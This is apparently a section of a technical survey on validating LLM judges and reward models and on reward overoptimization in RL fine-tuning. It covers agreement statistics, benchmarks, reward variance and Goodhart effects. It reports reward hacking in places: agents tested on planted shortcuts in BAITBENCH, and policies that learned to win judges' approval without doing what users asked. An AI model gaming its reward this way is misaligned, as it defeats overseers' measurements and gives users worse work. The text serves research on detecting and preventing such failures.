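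Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the judge can track changes in harmfulness but not its absolute level. Their main measure is the difference in harmfulness between responses to users who wanted encouragement or agreement and responses to more cautious users, and they argue that a constant offset in the judge's scores cancels out of this difference. It cancels only if it is the same for both kinds of user, and the sample can hardly test that because only 8 of the 150 validated responses were addressed to cautious users.

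The reward judge had much less validation. Eshuijs and colleagues compared it only with another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 3,300 responses. The two ratings were within one point of each other on the ten-point scale 11.6% of the time, compared with 82% for the harmfulness ratings. This is a limited problem for the study, which needed a flawed reward to see what models would learn from it. A developer who uses a reward judge to train good behavior has more reason to validate that judge than the one used for evaluation.

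### How the sample changes the answer

A random sample shows how a judge performs on typical outputs, but it may contain very few of the failures that matter. If 95% of answers are honest, a random sample of 500 contains about 25 dishonest ones. A specificity of 70% measured on those 25 answers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 88%. With 100 dishonest answers, the interval narrows to about 61% to 79%.

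A lab can include more dishonest answers in its sample, without paying for thousands of extra checks, by oversampling answers that look suspicious. It must then weight the results to undo the oversampling. If it sampled suspicious answers at ten times the rate of the others, each suspicious answer should count one-tenth as much in the overall figures. The lab can't estimate overall accuracy from such a sample unless it knows the sampling rates.

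*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Two LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, decided whether each submitted solution had cheated. Across 1,258 runs, the judges agreed 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.872.

Prasad, Anto and colleagues chose mostly difficult runs for a human check, especially ones on which the judges disagreed. Each judge matched the human on 19 of the 25 cases with clear labels, or 76%. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but the human gave the opposite answer on five of those 23. The team describes the check as an audit of disagreements, not an estimate of accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary runs is probably higher than 76%, but the sample can't show by how much.

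The 93.6% agreement rate doesn't measure accuracy either. When two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts, exactly one is right, but when they agree, both may be right or both wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 3.2% to 96.8%. The low end is unlikely, but only labels from outside the pair can rule it out. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of verdicts and with Claude on 93.5%. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.4 or Claude was favoring agents from its own model family, but all three judges could still be making the same mistakes.

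The judges also agreed much less on one of the three tasks, where the labels were random coin flips and an honest agent could only report that there was nothing to learn. The judges agreed on 86.4% of these runs, but one found cheating in 11.7% of them and the other in 21.0%. Because both called most runs clean, they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, and kappa was only 0.52.

### Reward-model benchmarks

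Developers can compare reward models on benchmarks, which serve as ready-made validation samples. *RewardBench* (2024), an early and widely used one, consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. A reward model gets a point for scoring the chosen response higher, so guessing earns 50%. Later benchmarks test narrower weaknesses. For example, RM-Bench tests whether reward models detect subtle changes in content and whether style biases their scores, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025).

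*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by using one correct response and three wrong ones, which reduces the score for guessing to 25%. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. This is part of the reason leading models score at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users.

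The gold standard varies across the six domains:

- Factuality uses two LLMs, which must agree that a response is accurate or inaccurate, with spot checks by people.
- Precise instruction following uses programs that check constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Math uses a majority vote among model answers, followed by a manual check of every item.
- Safety uses written criteria applied by GPT-4o, also with a manual check of every item.
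- Focus uses wrong responses that a model produced from slightly altered prompts. People checked the method but not every response.
- Ties uses manually checked questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer over another.

A score of 85% in factuality therefore means 85% agreement with labels on which two LLMs agreed, so the labels can contain mistakes that both LLMs make. The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. The published results include these:

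| Model | Instructions | Math | Ties | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 76.5 |

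The general-purpose models in the table date from 2025, and their successors may well score higher. The top reward model has only 8 billion parameters and beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on average, but trails it by 12 points in math, so the model with the best average may not be the best one for a given job. Averages from different papers may not be comparable. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its method. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predict best-of-n results much better than they predict training results.

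### What a validation report should state

A benchmark score can't replace validation on the lab's own prompts and outputs. For the honesty judge in the first table, a report might contain the following:

| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample source | Random answers from the last third of training, none of them used to write the judge's prompt | A judge tuned on the same answers will look better than it is |
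| Sample size | 400 honest and 100 dishonest answers; specificity 70%, interval 61% to 79% | The total of 500 hides how few answers the specificity rests on |
| Label reliability | Two experts labeled 200 of the answers independently, with κ = 0.72 | Noisy labels lower every agreement figure |
| Baseline | J is 0.65 for the judge, 0.70 for a held-out expert and 0 for always answering "honest" | The judge's figure has no meaning alone |
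| Results by subgroup | The judge catches 50 of 60 hesitant false answers, but only 20 of 40 fluent, confident ones | Training can push the model toward the group where the judge is weakest |

In the last row, the judge accepts half of the confident falsehoods but only a sixth of the hesitant ones. The overall specificity of 70% averages over this difference.

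## Whether agreement predicts success in training

A lab that has validated several proxies will usually train on the one that agrees best with the gold standard. This assumes that higher agreement produces a better model, but recent experiments give several reasons to doubt that.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (They are not the team that wrote the statistical survey.) Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to reproduce its scores.

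Some of these judges gave a score immediately. The others, called reasoning judges, wrote out their reasoning first. They were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The reasoning judges took more compute to run, so the largest of them had 8 billion parameters.

The team used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning judges generally agreed more closely with it. Earlier studies had found the same advantage on static benchmarks, including RewardBench and the one that Frick, Li and colleagues introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025). Fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably. The 14B judge without reasoning rose from 0.417 to 0.878, between the 4B reasoning judge (0.859) and the 8B one (0.893).

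Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from its own judge. The gold judge's scores on 1,000 held-out prompts were very different:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rises, then falls sharply |
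| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | Rises, then falls sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 0.860 | Rises, then falls sharply |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 0.859 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 0.893 | Keeps rising |

The policies trained with the highest-agreement judge in the table failed. Two of the reasoning judges have almost identical agreement, 0.860 and 0.859, but opposite results. Using larger judges without reasoning raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

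Agreement was more informative among similar judges. Liu and colleagues distilled three versions of the 8B judge from short, medium and long reasoning, with agreement of 0.799, 0.860 and 0.893. Training with the judges distilled from longer reasoning also produced better policies on average, so agreement would have been a good basis for choosing among these three.

But when the team read the outputs of the policies with high gold scores, they found that the policies had learned to win the judges' approval without doing what the user asked. The Llama policy did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. It also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, while Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Instructions added to the gold judge's prompt to target this behavior didn't fix the problem.

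In this experiment, agreement didn't predict the gold score, and the gold score didn't measure quality. A judge distilled from the gold judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, so that both overrate the same outputs, which could explain both failures. The 738 test examples couldn't reveal this because they came from other language models that hadn't trained against any of the judges. A short trial run might also have missed it, because the gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps before rising sharply.

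### Scores that rank well but teach slowly

Agreement can also fail to predict training results because ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the training update depends on both their order and the size of the gaps between them.

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a question. The full answer is true and complete. The vague answer is true but omits some of what the user needs, and the false answer is wrong. Averaged over everything the policy might write, a basic policy-gradient update pushes each answer by

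push(y) = π(y) · (S(y) − mean score)

where the mean is weighted by the answers' current probabilities. An answer therefore gets a strong push only if it is fairly likely and its score is well away from the mean. The table gives each answer's score under three scoring rules, with the resulting push in brackets.

| Answer | Starting probability | Gold standard | Squeezed proxy | Strict proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
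| Full | 5% | 1.0 (+0.0275) | 0.52 (+0.0007) | 1.0 (+0.0475) |
| Vague | 50% | 0.8 (+0.1750) | 0.51 (+0.0020) | 0 (−0.0250) |
| False | 45% | 0 (−0.2025) | 0.50 (−0.0027) | 0 (−0.0225) |

The squeezed proxy ranks the answers perfectly, but its training signal is 39 to 88 times weaker than the gold standard's. A lab that measured only ranking accuracy would not detect this difference.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this weakness with the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own outputs to a prompt:

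reward variance = average over y ~ π of (S(x, y) − mean score)²

The reward variance is 0.17 for the gold standard in the example and 0.00003 for the squeezed proxy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Dividing V by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to raising the gold-standard reward as well as the proxy's own score.

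Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the squeezed proxy, but not a proxy that already uses its full range, mostly to separate fluent text from gibberish that the policy never writes. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small score gaps between answers to the same prompt but enlarges any noise in them equally. The proofs cover the plain update with exact gradients, but Razin and colleagues argue from their experiments that the conclusions also hold for methods such as GRPO.

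Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a training method related to GRPO. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and outputs from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. On Pythia's outputs, the sixth model had an accuracy of 100% and a reward variance of 0.111. The other five had accuracies of 59% to 66% and variances of 0.314 to 0.630.

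The perfectly accurate model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), one of the proxies even did better than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was only 0.256. After one epoch, these were the correlations with the increase in the gold score:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with gold-score increase |
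|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on the existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate and slow. That choice partly explains the negative correlations for accuracy, and they note that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared.

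Accuracy matters more as training continues. With enough training on an inaccurate proxy, the gold score levels off sooner and may fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the gold score.

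### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

In the three-answer example, the strict proxy gives the vague answer 0, although its gold score is 0.8, and so fails to rank it above the false answer. It therefore orders only two of the three pairs correctly. Yet of the three scoring rules, only the strict proxy gives the full answer the strongest upward push.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains why such an error can help. Under the gold standard, the full answer starts with an advantage of 0.55 and the vague answer with 0.35. But the vague answer is ten times as likely, so its push is more than six times as strong. If we follow the updates in small steps, the policy reaches a point where it gives about 2% full answers, 97% vague and 1% false. The mean score is then about 0.80, so a vague answer is barely better than average, and the push on the full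 answer has dropped to about 0.004. The policy will eventually move to full answers, but only after a long period in which it barely changes.

Under the strict proxy, the vague answer is below average from the start, so the policy moves directly toward full answers. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. If its starting probability is p, leaving the mediocre output takes time of at least order p^(−14/13), compared with at most order 1/p when the proxy gives that output a low score. The proven ratio of these times grows very slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee a large speedup at realistic probabilities.

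Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effect on the gold score:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to produce the bad output |
| A bad but likely output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can stall on it |
| A wrong score is still below the policy's average | Benign: the output doesn't attract probability |
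| A very unlikely output gets a wrong score | Benign: its push is tiny |
| A mediocre but likely output gets a low score | Beneficial: the policy doesn't stall on it |

These errors are benign only under certain conditions. A low score for the best output does harm, even if that score is below the average. The guarantee for unlikely outputs also weakens with longer training, because the highest starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially with training time. A flaw that appears in one answer per thousand may therefore be harmless in a short run but serious in a long one.

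The theory's main theorem also makes the simplifying assumption that making one output more likely doesn't directly affect any other. In a language model, training on vague true answers may well make full true answers more likely, since the two have much in common. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output need not obstruct learning when training on it also makes the best output more likely. If training on it makes the best output less likely, the policy may never reach the best output.

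One experiment tested partial credit by training Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra instructions: to start the response with a verb, and to begin each word with the next letter of the alphabet. Before training, the model was much more likely to satisfy one of these than the other. When it got half a point for each instruction, it learned only the easier one. When it got a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. For other pairs of instructions, partial credit worked as well as requiring both, or better. Whether partial credit will help depends on what the model can already do, so a developer can't tell from the scoring rule alone.

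### Does a better accuracy measure help?

If some ranking errors are harmless, an accuracy measure that ignores them should predict training results better. Shang and colleagues define harm-aware accuracy for this purpose. Like ordinary pairwise accuracy, it accepts a preference example if the preferred output y⁺ outscores the rejected output y⁻, but it also accepts one in which y⁻ scores below the policy's average for that prompt:

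S(x, y⁻) < max(S(x, y⁺), mean score of the policy on x)

The mean is estimated from ten outputs per prompt, which takes little compute compared with a training run. Because of this term, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

The test used 13 public reward models to train each of four small language models, with ArmoRM again as the gold standard and three runs per combination. The correlations in the table below are rank correlations between accuracy and the increase in the gold score, calculated from the published results. The last two columns show how much of the best available increase a lab would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

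| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Loss, ordinary accuracy | Loss, harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helps with the two Llama models, makes no real difference for Qwen, and leads to a worse choice for OLMo. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are weak and sometimes negative, and suggest that rankings may contain too little information about underlying quality for any measure based on them to predict success in training well.

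The same reward model can help one policy and harm another, so a single accuracy figure cannot predict both results. Of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward produced the largest gold-score increase when used to train OLMo, although it ranked a middling 82.8% of the training examples correctly. When it was used to train Llama-3.2-1B, the gold score collapsed, and a GPT judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons.

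All these runs were short, with two passes over about 10,000 prompts. They mainly show which reward models improve a model quickly, and can't show which ones keep working over the longer training that caused problems in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

### When benchmarks are informative

Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-n results much better than training results, and the theory helps explain why. Best-of-n works as long as the best of the n outputs gets the highest score, regardless of the gaps between scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. A benchmark of ranking accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-n but a poor guide to choosing one for training.

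The benchmark's prompts matter too. When Shang and colleagues calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts relabeled by ArmoRM, it predicted training results much worse than accuracy on the training prompts did. The published leaderboard scores predicted results no better for Llama-3.2-3B. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score of the 13 reward models, 84.1, but produced the second-smallest gold-score increase. RM-Gemma-2B has the lowest listed score, 30.6, but produced the second-largest increase. A GPT judge also preferred the policy trained with RM-Gemma-2B, which had done poorly in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. Accuracy on the lab's own training prompts is the better check, but it also predicted results only weakly.

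A low average training error doesn't guarantee low regret either, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. Regret is the gold score of the best achievable policy minus that of the policy that training produces.

A proxy can agree closely with the gold score and still fail in training. Suppose 99.9% of a model's outputs have a gold score of 0.9, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 0.1% are worthless, with a gold score of 0, but the proxy gives them 1.0. The mean squared error is only 0.001. Under the KL-penalized objective described earlier, the odds of a worthless output grow by a factor of exp(0.1/β), where β is the penalty weight. With β = 0.1, worthless outputs rise from 0.1% to about 0.3%, and the regret is negligible. With the same proxy and the same measured error but β = 0.01, they rise to about 96%, and the average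 gold score falls from 0.90 to about 0.04.

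## How optimization turns proxy error into overestimation

The third premise of the argument from score to property is that the remaining errors do not affect the direction of training. Even random errors cast doubt on this premise, because selecting for high scores also selects for large positive errors.

### Selection alone

Best-of-n selection shows the effect in its simplest form. Suppose that a policy's outputs to a prompt have gold scores Y and proxy errors e that are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0. Their standard deviations are σ_Y and σ_e, and the proxy score S = Y + e has variance σ_S² = σ_Y² + σ_e². The expected gold score of the chosen output follows in three steps:

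1. The highest of n proxy scores averages σ_S · m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.
2. An output with proxy score s has an expected gold score of only (σ_Y²/σ_S²) · s, because the rest of the score is error. Selection looks only at S, so this also holds for the chosen output.
3. Multiplying the two gives

expected gold score = (σ_Y²/σ_S) · m(n)

If both variances are 1, σ_S is 1.41. With n = 16, m(n) is 1.77, so the chosen output has an average proxy score of 2.50 and an average gold score of 1.25. The proxy therefore overestimates the chosen output by 1.25 on average, even though its average error over all outputs is zero. Selecting by the gold score would have given an average gold score of 1.77.

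| Outputs drawn | Proxy score of the chosen output | Its gold score | Gold score if the gold standard had chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selecting by the proxy takes about 100 outputs to match the improvement from selecting by the gold standard among 16. In general, selecting by the proxy yields a fraction r of the improvement that selecting by the gold standard would yield from the same number of outputs, where r is the correlation between S and Y (here 0.71). A fraction r² of the gain in the proxy score is real. If this model described the honesty example, and the score had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' labels, only about half of the rise from 0.70 to 0.85 would be an improvement in honesty.

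Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same model to describe what they call regressional Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They point out that under this model the gold score always rises with the proxy score. The model therefore explains overestimation but not runs in which the gold score falls.

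### Why the gold score can fall

Rare, very large errors can make the average gold score of the best-of-n output fall as n grows. Suppose the gold scores are standard normal as before, but the proxy is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 outputs and adds 10 to the remaining one, regardless of its quality. With n = 16, few draws contain an overscored output, and the chosen output has an average gold score of 1.74. With n = 100 the average is 2.27, but with n = 1,000 it drops to 1.37, because most draws contain an overscored output, which is chosen even if it is bad. With n = 10,000 the average recovers slightly, to 1.50, because each draw usually contains several overscored outputs and the best of them is chosen.

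The recovery happens because all the large errors are the same size. When still larger errors exist further out, selection keeps finding them. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

exp(tx) · P(score > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can't control the average proxy score when the score is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the starting policy. For any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, some policy stays within the limit and has an average proxy score above the target.

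The proof constructs this policy by choosing a cutoff t and raising the chance of scoring above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(S > t)), which shrinks to zero as t grows if the tail is heavy. For example, suppose the chance of scoring above t is t⁻³ and c is 10. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of about 0.15. With a cutoff of 100,000, the KL divergence is only 0.002 for a gain at least as large. If the chance were exp(−t) instead, which is a light tail, the KL divergence would be about 10 at both cutoffs.

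If the gold score is light-tailed, a policy this close to its starting point can't have a much higher gold score than it started with. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for an enormous proxy score with no real improvement. The theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it proves only that such policies exist. Training may never find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence and the score would both grow.

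A second theorem covers selection that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. It has three conditions:

- The error is independent of the gold score, which has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed.
- The gold score has a much thinner tail: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(Y > t)/P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows.

As the threshold rises, the average gold score then returns to its starting value. With light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on the gold score, the result is the opposite, and more optimization raises the gold score indefinitely. (The version for thresholds needs a slightly stronger condition on the error's tail.)

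Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. A smaller, Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens did too, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence from this search 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

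If heavy tails are absent, a falling gold score is more likely to be caused by error that depends on quality. In one of their examples, this happens without any heavy tail or average bias. Gold scores are standard normal. The proxy is exactly right about outputs with gold scores above 1 or below −1, but its errors on the mediocre outputs in between have a standard deviation of 2. The average gold score is about 0.74 for outputs with proxy scores above 1, but only about 0.34 for those with proxy scores above 3, because nearly all of the latter are mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

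Error can also grow as the policy moves away from the outputs the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model can learn that length is good without limit. That rule holds for the lengths in the data, but the policy can write longer answers, and beyond some point the extra length no longer improves them. A validation sample drawn from the original range of lengths would not reveal this error.

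### Measuring overoptimization

Most later work on overoptimization builds on an experiment by Gao and colleagues. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, and in each of 100,000 pairs of outputs they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, a policy-gradient method, and tracked the proxy and gold scores. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and only one set of RL experiments used a KL penalty.

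The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. A larger a means a faster initial rise, and a larger b means an earlier and steeper fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the d at its peak also determines the best n, the number of outputs to draw. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best n is about 150 and the gain is 1. Reducing b to 0.2 raises the best n to about 1,400 and the gain to 1.25.

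Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results of a run with n = 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. It was the best fit among several candidates, and it can't hold for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which affected larger proxies less. As proxies grew, b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while a could stay constant for reinforcement learning. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much new data helped substantially.

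A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, so it gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating this to much more capable models, which might manipulate the proxy in ways GPT-3 could not.

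The finding on KL penalties raises the most doubt about standard practice. When the team varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty kept the policy from moving as far, which affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the run early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the overestimate. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it agrees with the experiments on reasoning judges described earlier, where a KL penalty didn't prevent the gold score from falling either.

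KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a divergence of 10 can mean severe overoptimization with one method and very little with the other. The two methods look much more alike when their results are plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

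### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same gap between preferred and rejected outputs. They ran each method with seven penalty weights. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

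With a weak penalty, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then declined. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO, where it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the data don't favor either formula.

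Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the model. The loss compares only outputs in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of what the model could write. In their simplest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two annotators' opposite preferences between the first and second. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on the third, which no annotator has seen. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

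Rafailov and colleagues measured the pairwise accuracy of the scores that the trained policies imply. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with the win rate, so it didn't reveal the problem.

### How much improvement a dataset can support

The results of Gao and colleagues leave a practical question open: if a lab has M preference comparisons, how far should it let the policy move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer it with a bound on the gain in gold score. For a KL budget K, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

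√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit on real improvement. If K is well below log M, the lab has collected comparisons it isn't using. If K is well above log M, further movement can't produce real improvement and risks overoptimization.

The theoretical model assumes a large universe of responses whose gold scores are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses is relevant. The starting policy does not depend on the gold scores, while the trained policy can depend on the comparisons in any way. The precise bound on the gain is σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

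**The KL budget.** A standard inequality limits how much the average of any quantity f can rise between two distributions: the new average is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the old average of exp(f). Aouad and colleagues apply it to f = t · (Y − mean), for any t > 0. Since the starting policy chooses without regard to the gold scores, the log term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

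gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits how much any policy can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. At best, a policy picks the best of the relevant responses in the data. The expected maximum of k normal draws is at most σ√(2 log k), so the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where the added 1 accounts for the option of choosing none of them.

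To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives their complete ranking. The policy draws a random subset of about exp(K) relevant responses from this set and picks the best. The result is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when K and M are large. Random noise in the comparisons changes the constants for small datasets but not the form of the law.

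The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Ignoring p, doubling the number of comparisons raises the data limit by these amounts:

| Comparisons | √log M before doubling | √log M after doubling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | 2.66 | 5.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 3.15 | 3.7% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 3.65 | 2.7% |

Doubling the limit requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Each doubling of M justifies raising K by only 0.69, which for best-of-n means drawing about twice as many outputs.

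Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used it for best-of-n selection from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The law also fit well for the larger proxies and when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

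The experiment rules out gains proportional to the amount of data, but it supports the square root less firmly. A curve in log M without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and it fit slightly better than the proposed law when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the square root fit the larger proxies better. The team increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons each, so the curves combine the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts. They trained no policies and only selected from or reweighted existing responses. They also used the gold score to find the best n, which a lab can't do without gold labels.

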